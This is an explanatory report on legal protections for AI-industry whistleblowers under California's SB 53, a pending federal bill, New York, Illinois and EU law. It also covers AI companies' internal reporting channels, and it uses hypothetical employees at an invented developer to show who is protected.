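Covered employees can make either type of report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over them at work, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. They can also use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline.

In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (2025), Princeton researcher Sophie Luskin finds this list unclear. She asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the country's, and whether a member of Congress is a federal authority. The term very likely means California's Attorney General, because the act elsewhere requires the Attorney General to send the state legislature an annual summary of these reports. The US Attorney General would count as a federal authority anyway. The question about Congress is harder,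 and LawAI is also unsure of the answer. An employee who wants to brief a senator would be safer going to a federal agency first.

The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information shows a danger or a violation, the same test as in section 1102.5. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, which covered employees may use under the looser standard of good faith.

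### What protection consists of

SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against covered employees for these reports. Developers also may not adopt or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents such a report, or enter into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report protected by section 1102.5.

SB 53 is much narrower than a ban on non-disparagement agreements. It would make OpenAI's old exit terms illegal to the extent that they stopped a covered employee from going to the Attorney General. A contract that only forbade public criticism, and expressly allowed reports to the authorities, would probably be lawful. The act does not mention former employees or say whether a company may cancel vested equity. If a company cancelled the equity of someone who had reported a danger, a court could treat that as retaliation, but the act does not explicitly prohibit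 such cancellations.

Frontier developers must tell covered employees about these rights, either by displaying a notice at work and giving new and remote staff an equivalent, or by sending a written notice at least once a year and making sure each covered employee acknowledges it. Only the annual notice requires a company to decide which employees are covered, and the resulting list could be useful evidence in a later lawsuit.

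If an employee sues, the act makes the case easier to prove than an ordinary dismissal claim. Suppose Maya, who runs biological weapons testing at Halden, the invented large frontier developer from earlier, reports a danger to the Attorney General. Six weeks later, Halden fires her for missing deadlines. Maya first has to show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the firing, though it need not have been the only or main reason. Halden must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard, that it would have fired her over the deadlines anyway. If her earlier performance reviews were good, Halden will probably lose.

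Because court cases take years and a model launch may be weeks away, the act allows Maya to ask a court for an order against Halden while her case is pending. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that Halden broke the rule. In deciding what is just, the judge must consider whether her treatment would scare other covered employees out of speaking up. The order stays in force while Halden appeals, but Halden may still discipline her for something unrelated.

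An order reinstating Maya may be the most direct way these sections could affect a release. Amanda Askell's colleagues at Anthropic took her concerns into account because she was present, and a reinstated Maya could at least be present too. But the order covers only how Halden treats Maya, so it gives the judge no power over the model she complained about.

A court may also award reasonable lawyers' fees to an employee who wins. Lawyers disagree about what else an employee could get. Luskin objects that the act does not specify back pay, compensation or punitive damages, which are typical of whistleblower laws, and predicts litigation over them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advises employers in *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) that employees can seek damages for any harm they suffer. The act makes its remedies cumulative with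 those under other California laws, which favours the firm's reading. Luskin also notes that the act leaves companies free to require arbitration.

### The $10,000 penalty and the $1 million cap

State penalties for retaliation are small. LawAI points out that SB 53 did not raise the $10,000 maximum in section 1102.5. By contrast, a large frontier developer can owe up to $1 million per violation for filing a false safety statement, failing to report an incident or breaching its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for that penalty, and the section that creates it does not list retaliation.

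Both figures are small compared with the companies' revenue. A company with $500 million a year, the lowest revenue at which a developer counts as large, takes in $10,000 about every ten and a half minutes and $1 million in less than 18 hours. If a safety review promised in the company's framework would delay a flagship launch by a month, skipping the review and paying the maximum penalty could be cheaper. However, repeated violations and bad publicity might cost the company more than the fine.

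The penalty section sets fines only for large developers. Smaller frontier developers must still report incidents and avoid false statements, and their employees may report violations.

The bill also does not clearly name an agency to pursue companies for retaliation, according to a fiscal summary in the analysis by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025). The summary projects costs for both the Department of Justice and the Labor Commissioner. In practice, the threat of a lawsuit by the employee is probably the main deterrent.

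### Four disclosures

Rosa works in communications at Halden. The company's public report on a new model claims that outside testers found it gave no meaningful help with biological weapons. Rosa has read the testers' findings and knows they found that it gave a great deal of help. She sends the findings to the Attorney General.

Rosa is protected even though she doesn't work on safety. A materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk breaks SB 53, and any employee may report a violation without estimating how many people the model might kill. Halden might argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Halden could then avoid the penalty, but Rosa would still be protected as long as she had reasonable cause to believe the statement broke the law. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical company, which misrepresented its tests of a model capable of cyberattacks, would be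 in the same position as Halden today if SB 53 applied to it.

Tomas is an engineer who makes Halden's models run faster. He finds logs showing that an unreleased model can break into the control systems of water utilities without human direction, and he thinks the model could poison a town. Halden has said nothing false about the model. Tomas takes the logs to a federal agency.

The danger he describes meets the definition of catastrophic risk, and a federal agency is a permitted recipient. But his job does not involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so he is probably not a covered employee. Section 1102.5 does not help him without a violation. Neither statute would protect him if he had only told his manager. Luskin suggests that people like him could rely on the common law rule against firings that violate public policy, which LawAI has criticised as unpredictable.

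Halden's own framework might protect Tomas. If Halden promised there to restrict the internal use of any model that can attack infrastructure, and has ignored the promise, Tomas is reporting a violation and his job title no longer matters. His protection thus depends on a document his employer wrote, and a vague framework gives staff less to report than a strict one. A company can also change its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so Halden could loosen a promise shortly before it would have broken it.

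Ines works for a small testing firm that Halden pays to attack its models before release. She gets one model to give expert-level help with a nerve agent. When Halden decides to launch the model anyway, she writes to the Attorney General.

Ines has seen the kind of evidence SB 53 was meant to bring out, but the law does not protect her against Halden because she is not Halden's employee. Halden can drop her firm, and other testing firms will notice. Section 1102.5 could protect her from being fired by her own firm, but only if Halden's conduct broke a law. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full time for one company on long contracts might persuade a court that they are really employees. Greenberg Traurig warns developers that California defines "employee" broadly and can treat two companies as joint employers. Ines would have a weaker case because she has several clients and works on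 short projects.

Suppose Maya, the head of biological weapons testing, shows her results to a newspaper reporter. She is a covered employee under any reading of the act, and her evidence is strong, but reporters are not on the act's list of recipients. LawAI notes that the act does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. Halden can fire her and may be able to sue her for breach of confidentiality.

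It does not help Maya much to go to the Attorney General in March before she goes to the reporter in April, because SB 53 protects only the March report. Halden would claim that it fired her for the leak, and it would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her without the March report. An email trail about the leak might be enough. Publicity got OpenAI to drop its exit terms within a week in 2024, but SB 53 does not protect employees who go to the press.

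### How the bill narrowed

*Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) describes an earlier version of the bill that would have protected far more people than the enacted law does.

| | July 2025 bill | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report a lawful danger | Any employee of the developer | Covered employees |
| Staff of outside firms that assess catastrophic risk | Developers could not use rules or contracts to silence them | No protection |
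| The danger | The developer's activities pose a catastrophic risk | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk |
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |

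Every change in the table narrowed the law except the lower casualty threshold, which broadened it. The July bill would have protected Tomas and kept Halden from silencing Ines.

The two most important cuts to eligibility came in a single week. The California Legislature's (2025) floor analysis of the 2 September version describes protections for "employees and contractors". Its analysis of the next version, three days later, no longer lists contractors among those protected. The new version also introduced the category of covered employees. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Senate had passed a much earlier version without opposition in May.

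Nobody has said publicly who asked for the change. Shortly after the bill passed, Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details of the end-of-session amendments. His office later declined to name the organisations involved. The reporters requested legislative records and received letters to committees, but no direct communications with Wiener or his staff. His spokesman acknowledged that the senator had held discussions with TechNet, a technology trade group, and that Anthropic had given "technical assistance" before it publicly supported the law.

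The best available account of why the bill's list of protected people was narrowed comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored it. He told the Public Press that AI companies had raised concerns about the public relations and economic harm that could follow from protecting insiders who might reveal proprietary information. He defended the result as a balance, arguing that the more people the law protected, the more of them might use it unfairly against their employers. His argument is an odd fit for the text that passed. No version of the bill that these analyses describe protected leaks to the press, so narrowing the list did little to stop them. An engineer who sends a trade secret to the Attorney General has not published it, and the act exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law.

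### Critics and defenders

The critics' best point is that the law leaves out contractors and some employees. The expert report that Newsom commissioned had suggested that protecting contractors and third parties as well as employees could strengthen accountability. The Public Press reports that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry, and LawAI adds that companies frequently use them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The law's defenders can reply that the covered employees are best placed to judge a risk, so their reports will be better informed, an advantage LawAI concedes. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out the sales department, but it does not justify leaving out Ines.

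Critics also argue that the casualty threshold will deter whistleblowers. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group that supported an early draft, told the Public Press that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause so much damage. Luskin makes a similar complaint about the standard of proof. Both somewhat overstate the legal burden, since employees need reasonable cause for their belief and do not have to prove that the harm would occur. But the threshold could still deter reports, because an employee deciding whether to risk a career would have to guess how a judge might later view an estimate of 60 deaths. LawAI notes that New York, by contrast, protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

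SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger before anyone is hurt. The Public Press makes the more serious charge that the law mostly protects employees only after somebody has been hurt, and its comparison with other industries marks SB 53 as offering no protection before harm occurs, but this is a misreading. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees are covered and which incidents companies must report. Covered employees are protected when they report a danger from a catastrophic risk, and a risk is by definition something that has not happened yet. When the reporters asked Wiener about warnings given before any harm, he thought the law applied both before and after, and the text supports him.

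The criticism does apply to a smaller gap. The act does not protect a covered employee who warns of an accident that might kill ten people if no law has been broken. Once the accident has happened, the company must report it to the state, and employees can report the company if it doesn't. LawAI regrets that the law encourages companies to log incidents more than it encourages staff to warn of them.

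Wiener's main defence of SB 53 is that it protects reports of unsafe practices that break no law, and he called it the first law he knew of to do so. It was a real advance for AI companies in California. Before 2026, a safety researcher at OpenAI who told a federal agency about a dangerous but lawful model had no clear statutory protection, and now they probably do. But other whistleblower laws already protected such reports. The Public Press points to federal laws for aviation, cars and railways that protect workers who report hazards even if no one has broken a rule, and to a California statute that does the same for health care workers. Those laws also cover contractors.

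Some in industry thought even this much protection was dangerous. Chamber of Progress, a technology trade association, told legislators that the definition of catastrophic risk left room for subjective interpretation by whistleblowers and regulators. It warned that companies might face investigations based on assumptions about what a model could do, and that the uncertainty might push AI development out of the state. The association was criticizing an earlier draft, and the enacted definition is narrower. A vague definition also frightens employees, who have more to lose than the company if a court disagrees with them.

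If the association is right about the effect on pace, the first sign should be companies moving staff or training out of California to escape reports. Neither the association's letter nor the critics give an example of this. But the version that passed is a weak test of the prediction, because it protects few people and its penalties are small.

The Public Press and Luskin have both criticized the exemption for lawful federal activity. The Pentagon announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, and the Public Press reporters fear that staff could lose protection if they warn about an accident with a military system. Luskin draws a comparison with the nuclear tests in Nevada, which were lawful but harmed people's health for decades. The exemption should not remove protection from every report about a model that the government uses, because the same model may be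 dangerous when others use it. An employee whose only concern is the military's own lawful use of the model would have a much weaker claim to protection.

### Which companies the law covers

In January 2026 SB 53 applied to very few companies. LawAI knew of only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was large. So only OpenAI clearly had to publish a framework, follow it and run an anonymous reporting channel for its staff. A month earlier, the Public Press had described Anthropic as one of the large firms subject to the law.

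The disagreement arises partly because the threshold depends on how much computation a company uses in training, which it need not publish. The act creates no public register of frontier developers. The 10^26-operation threshold counts the original training run and everything the developer adds later, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards a model for good results). A company crosses it as soon as it begins a run intended to be big enough, so staff can gain protection before the model exists.

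Each new generation of models tends to use more computing power, so the law almost certainly covers more companies now than it did in January. OpenAI and xAI were already over the threshold, and they remain frontier developers because they once trained a frontier model. Anthropic, Google and Meta are the most likely additions. Outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing how much computing power those three companies used, and an employee on a product team may not know either.

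At a company below the threshold, Maya would lose her right to report a danger that breaks no law. Rosa's report there might no longer describe a violation, because SB 53's ban on misleading safety statements applies only to frontier developers. The Labor Code also covers only people whose employment contracts come under California law, according to LawAI. A researcher at a London office would ordinarily have to rely on British law.

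SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the US Attorney General to sue to overturn state AI regulations, which leaves some doubt about how long SB 53 will last in its present form. California itself seems unlikely to change the law soon. Wiener said in November 2025 that he had no plans to update it, and the overview in National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) does not list whistleblowing among the subjects of that year's new laws. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to redefine frontier models and developers, but its brief does not include the definition of a covered employee.

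## Whistleblower laws and bills outside California

SB 53 does little for people like Tomas, the engineer who does not work on safety, or Ines, the outside tester. A federal bill would help both of them, but Congress has not passed it. New York and Illinois already protect some reports of dangers even when no law has been broken, and since August 2026 the European Union has protected people who report breaches of its AI Act.

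### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Charles Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. OpenAI's old contracts were part of the bill's background. Princeton CITP notes that a whistleblowers' letter Grassley's office obtained in 2024 accused OpenAI of requiring staff to get approval before disclosing information to federal authorities.

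The bill protects current and former employees and independent contractors. Unlike SB 53, it has no threshold for computing power or revenue and does not depend on the person's job. It defines an employer as anyone engaged in commerce who pays a person for work, so Tomas and an engineer at a start-up that has never trained a large model would both have the same rights as Maya, the head of biological weapons testing. Ines's own firm could not fire her for reporting Halden, but the bill probably would not stop Halden from dropping the firm, because Halden does not pay her. If she were a freelancer whom Halden paid directly, the bill would protect her against Halden.

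The U.S. Senate text lets these people report two kinds of problem:

1. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could allow someone to steal or otherwise acquire AI technology at or beyond the state of the art.
2. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

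The first category would let a security engineer report a weakness before anyone exploits it, but it would not cover a weakness that exposes only an outdated model.

The second has no minimum number of deaths, so an employee could report the lawful danger to 40 people that SB 53 leaves out. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal whistleblower law has used the "substantial and specific" test for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before a worker may report a danger. They consider the bill the strongest proposal so far.

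However, the bill protects reports of a company's failure to respond to a danger, which may not cover the first report of the danger itself. Suppose Tomas discovers that Halden's model can break into water utilities and immediately emails his manager, who knew nothing about it. Read literally, the bill does not protect that email, because Halden has not yet failed to respond, but it would protect a second one sent after Halden had ignored the first. A court might well be more generous, since the bill expressly protects reports to managers and would achieve little if the first warning did not count. SB 53 avoids the problem by covering company activities that create a danger.

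Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. This would make clear that an employee may brief a senator, which is uncertain under SB 53. The bill would also protect people who testify in an investigation, but not people who go to a journalist.

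Sayidali and colleagues describe a case that shows what the bill might change. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53 probably would not have helped her unless the launch broke a law, because this kind of harm is unlikely to meet its definition of catastrophic risk. Under the federal bill, she would have had a claim if she reasonably believed that OpenAI was failing to deal with a substantial and specific danger to children.

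### Remedies and waivers

A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the secretary did not make a final decision within 180 days, the worker could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The burdens of proof come from an aviation safety law and match those in SB 53.

The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) makes the bill sound more generous than it is by highlighting its six-year time limit. That limit applies to the lawsuit, which a worker can bring only after complaining to the Secretary of Labor. The complaint follows the procedures in the aviation law, which allows 90 days to file, so a worker who spent four months looking for a lawyer first could lose the claim.

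Workers who win would get their old job back with the same seniority, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Suppose Maya earns $400,000 a year and spends 18 months out of work after Halden fires her. Halden would owe her $1.2 million, twice her $600,000 in lost pay, before interest and other damages. That might be enough to make Maya willing to risk her career, but it is much less likely to worry Halden, which takes in that much in less than a day.

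Under the federal bill, no contract could waive these rights, and an employer could not force a worker to go through arbitration before seeking relief. SB 53 has no such rule on arbitration. The federal bill also covers "post-employment" terms, so a company could not cancel a former researcher's vested equity, or exclude them from a tender offer, for going to an agency. Daniel Kokotajlo would still have faced much the same choice in 2024, because he wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI in public, which the bill would not protect.

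An employee's conduct also has to be "lawful". Halden could argue that Maya broke the law by copying confidential test results, even if she gave them only to a regulator. The bill does not explicitly allow employees to take documents, so she would need legal advice before copying any.

### The attempt to pass it in September 2026

In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, according to The Legal 500. This procedure lets the Senate pass a bill without the usual debate and vote unless a senator objects. The attempt appears to have failed, since The Legal 500 reported on 5 November that the bill was still pending. The Legal 500 did not describe how the attempt ended or name an objector.

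At about the same time, a Republican blocked a separate AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner, as Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*. That objection does not show who opposed Grassley's bill, though the two episodes are easy to confuse.

The whistleblower bill is with the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee. Twenty-two groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. The National Whistleblower Center, one of those groups, describes the bill as stalled in committee.

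Broader AI legislation had also stalled. Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a separate safety bill but expected no committee action before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Democrats then won both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that it was still unclear what shape the new majority's AI legislation would take.

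Grassley's bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and it would then have to be reintroduced. The change of majority will not necessarily hurt its chances, since half of the original sponsors were Democrats.

In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress reliably passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of reaching a vote. They also say the amendment extended protection to contractors, but the 2025 text already covered them.

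### The House drafts and the fate of SB 53

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Sayidali and colleagues report that it had whistleblower protections, which they praise less than those in Grassley's bill. Obernolte also co-sponsored the House version of that bill.

The drafters split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) explains that they split off eleven bills, which the House Science Committee approved in July. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which went to another committee. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and suggested that the House could recombine the bills for a vote in December.

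It is unclear what happened to the whistleblower protections in the split. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the FRONTIER Act's audits, its penalties and the commerce secretary's power to suspend dangerous development, but does not mention protections for employees.

Grassley's bill has no clause overriding state law, so it would leave SB 53 in place. The House proposals are a greater threat to it. The June draft would have blocked state laws on how AI models are built for three years, but not general laws such as those on consumer protection. According to Trahan's office, the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

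According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The section does not list whistleblower protection, so SB 53's ban on retaliation might survive.

The protection could still become less useful. Rosa, the communications employee, could safely report Halden's misleading safety claim because SB 53 made such claims illegal. If federal law displaced that rule, she would no longer be reporting a breach of state law. She would keep her protection if the FRONTIER Act included a similar ban, because California's general whistleblower statute also covers breaches of federal law. If the federal rule were weaker, she could lose that protection even though Congress had left the whistleblower statute intact.

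According to Trahan's more recent summary, dated 19 November, the bill would let more protective state laws stand, so SB 53 would probably remain in force if that version passed. The Senate might be less willing to preserve state laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would override state AI laws and give the federal government power to block unsafe models.

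In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year federal freeze, Broadband Breakfast reports. One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. The bill passed a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to a leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died. The White House objected to the whole bill, so its letter is weak evidence that the administration opposes whistleblower protection in particular.

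### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act imposes safety duties on developers of the most powerful models from 1 January 2027. It does not appear to add whistleblower protections, but New York employees can rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers every industry.

Section 740 protects reports of an employer's practice that the worker reasonably believes breaks a law or poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It covers current employees, former employees and individual contractors, who may report to a supervisor or a public body, including Congress. They must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger. A court can order reinstatement and lost pay, a civil penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful.

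An engineer with Tomas's evidence would therefore be better protected in a New York office than in San Francisco, because New York's protection would not depend on whether his job involved managing catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act will add to this protection by creating more duties whose violation an employee could report, much as SB 53 did for Rosa.

Sayidali and colleagues name New York as the exception among states that mostly protect reports of illegality, but Illinois is another. Since January 2025, the Illinois Whistleblower Act has protected employees who in good faith report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether to a government agency or to a supervisor. The employee can recover lost pay, up to $10,000 in damages, and a penalty of up to $10,000. The act also covers reports of breaches of state law, so an employee could use it to report a company that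 ignored SB 315, the state's frontier AI law, whatever protections SB 315 itself contains. But probably few of the people who train the most powerful models work in Illinois.

### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, requires member states to protect people who report breaches of certain EU laws. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of that act from 2 August 2026. People who reported breaches before then might have been protected if their reports concerned a subject the directive already covered, such as product safety or privacy.

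The directive mainly protects reports of legal breaches, not reports of dangers that are lawful. This limit matters less than it does in the United States because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. If Halden knew that its model gave expert help with nerve agents and released it without adequate safeguards, it would probably be breaking the law. The directive also counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach, even if it is technically legal.

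It covers people who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, former staff and employees of suppliers. Ines would qualify if she worked in France. If she reported Halden and then suffered harm, the law would presume retaliation unless whoever caused the harm could justify it on other grounds. Member states must also protect her from liability for disclosing trade secrets if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

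The EU also protects some public disclosures. If Maya worked in Paris, she could report her results to the authorities and then go to a newspaper if they took no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She could go to the newspaper immediately if she had reasonable grounds to believe the danger to the public was imminent. SB 53 would not protect her in either case if she worked in San Francisco.

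The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can send encrypted, anonymous reports about model providers in any official EU language, then receive updates and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. This helps people who fear that an agency might ignore an anonymous tip because it cannot check the details.

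The EU rules help Americans much less. An engineer in San Francisco can send the AI Office a report, but would struggle to enforce French employment law against a Californian employer. The directive also doesn't cover staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters, but British law protects them if they report that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken.

### How the laws compare

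| Law | Who has protection | What they may report | Does it cover public disclosure? | Rewards | What retaliation can cost the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | No | None | Reinstatement, double lost pay, damages |
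| California's SB 53 | Covered employees of frontier developers | Breaches of law, dangers from catastrophic risk | No | None | Court orders, legal fees and probably damages |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | Current and former employees, individual contractors | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers | No | None | Reinstatement, lost pay, penalty of up to $10,000, possible punitive damages |
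| Illinois Whistleblower Act | Employees | Breaches of law, substantial and specific dangers | No | None | Reinstatement, lost pay, damages and penalty of up to $10,000 each |
| EU Whistleblower Directive with the AI Act | Workers, contractors, suppliers' staff, former staff | Breaches of the AI Act and other listed EU laws | Yes, under certain conditions | None | Compensation, and penalties that each country sets |

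Unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, none of these laws pays whistleblowers rewards. The Legal 500 notes that an AI whistleblower might still earn money under the federal False Claims Act, which lets people sue on the government's behalf over fraud. The Act could apply if a company lied about its model's safety to win a federal contract, but not if it was honest about the model's dangers.

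Grassley's bill and the New York and Illinois laws mainly strengthen the second step in the chain from danger to delay, in which employees become free to speak. SB 53 also helps with the third step, getting the report to a recipient, because it requires large developers to run an internal channel. The EU does more for the third step through the AI Office's reporting tool, and it also strengthens the fourth because the AI Office can fine a provider or restrict its model.

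With the invented numbers from the first section, about 2.6% of dangers end in a delay. If a federal whistleblower law raised the share of employees who felt free to speak from 50% to 70%, that figure would rise to about 3.6%. If the share of recipients with power to act, the fourth step, rose from 10% to 30% instead, it would rise to about 7.7%. Grassley's bill would make the first kind of change and the FRONTIER Act the second, and Congress could pass either without the other.

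## Reports made inside the company

A company's executives can postpone a launch or stop a training run the same day they receive a report, while an outside agency may have no power to act on one. Employees also tend to report internally first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers in 2021 had done so. If employees' reports slow AI laboratories, internal reports probably account for most of the slowing. They are also the hardest to study, because companies rarely announce that an employee persuaded them not to do something.

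### The channel that SB 53 requires

Since January 2026, large frontier developers have had to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report dangers anonymously. Suppose Maya, Halden's head of biological weapons testing, finds that a new model gives expert help with nerve agents, and her manager is not interested. Under the text on FindLaw, the process works like this:

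1. Maya sends an anonymous report. She has to believe in good faith that Halden's activities present a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk, or that Halden has broken SB 53's rules for developers.
2. Every month, Halden must tell her how its investigation is going and what it has done in response.
3. At least once a quarter, Halden must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If Maya has accused one of them of wrongdoing, Halden need not share her report with that person, though the act does not forbid it.

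The quarterly report is the step most likely to affect a release, because directors can overrule the chief executive, but it is slow. If Halden shares reports on the last day of each quarter and Maya files hers on 5 April, the directors may not read it until 30 June, almost six weeks after a 20 May launch. Maya would have had one update before the launch, in which Halden could truthfully have told her only that it was still looking into the matter. The act does not require Halden to delay the release in the meantime.

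The monthly updates may matter more for what Maya does next. LawAI points out that an employee who gets a poor response can take the issue outside the company. Maya can go to the Attorney General without waiting for an update, but a month of vague answers might persuade her to do it.

### Where the channel can fail

SB 53 does not define a "reasonable" process. LawAI worries that a company could put the process in the hands of its own lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or of an executive whose conduct an employee has reported. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) notes that the National Whistleblower Center advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

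Anonymity also offers limited protection. LawAI thinks companies can probably work out who sent a report, and the act does not explicitly bar them from trying. Restricting the channel to covered employees makes the sender easier to identify, but opening it to everyone only partly helps, because the details of a report can identify its author. If six people have seen the nerve agent results, Maya is one of six suspects no matter how many colleagues can use the channel. She could leave out the details, but then Halden might have too little information to investigate.

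The act lets employees use the channel in good faith, but it protects them from retaliation only if they had "reasonable cause to believe" what they reported. If a tester at Halden sincerely misreads a log and reports a danger that no careful colleague would have seen there, the tester has used the channel properly. But if Halden identifies and fires them, they may have no claim under this part of the act. An expert with strong evidence has little to fear from this gap. It matters more for early warnings based on a few odd results, which leave the most time to fix a model.

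Experience elsewhere suggests that internal reporting is risky. AIWI says that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. If 75% of all whistleblowers reported internally first, those who did would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't. This estimate is rough because the 75% figure describes successful whistleblowers and the two groups may differ in other ways. Companies also cannot punish whistleblowers they don't know about, which could explain part of the gap.

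### What five companies offer their staff

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scores companies' reporting policies from 0 to 10, using 29 measures drawn mostly from international standards. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table compares the index's July 2026 scores with those in the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025).

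| Company | What outsiders can read | Score in 2025 | Score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | General channels in Google's code of conduct | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | A full policy | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | General channels in its code of conduct | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These scores partly measure how much a company tells the institute, which gives zero where it has no information. Meta's score more than doubled, but Meta did not answer the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey and did answer in 2026. Google DeepMind's score depends heavily on the company's own description of rules that outsiders cannot read.

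Small differences in score among the top three companies mean little. The institute gave OpenAI a zero on whether investigators can exchange messages with anonymous reporters, although OpenAI promises this in its policy. Changing that zero to a ten would raise OpenAI's overall score to about 5.6.

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, the month Daniel Kokotajlo resigned and faced the exit contract. The current policy, dated 12 January (OpenAI, 2026), covers all staff, including contractors. They can use the line to report any good-faith concern that a model could cause harm, with no minimum number of deaths. An engineer like Tomas, who is probably not a covered employee under SB 53, could therefore use it. OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to Congress or the Attorney General without notifying the company, which is clearer than SB 53's reference to a "federal authority".

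OpenAI handles safety concerns less formally than misconduct. If somebody reports fraud, it aims to acknowledge the report within two business days, investigate, and give an update within 30 days. If somebody reports a dangerous model, the Compliance team consults experts to see whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. The team can take the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or a committee of the board. OpenAI says this review is "not considered a formal investigation", and it promises the reporter only a notice when the review ends.

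Such a review could uncover a danger that executives had missed. It is less useful to an employee whose executives know about the danger and want to launch anyway, because Compliance may conclude that the people with authority over the launch have already decided. AIWI also notes that the policy does not mention the monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires, though OpenAI may provide them in practice.

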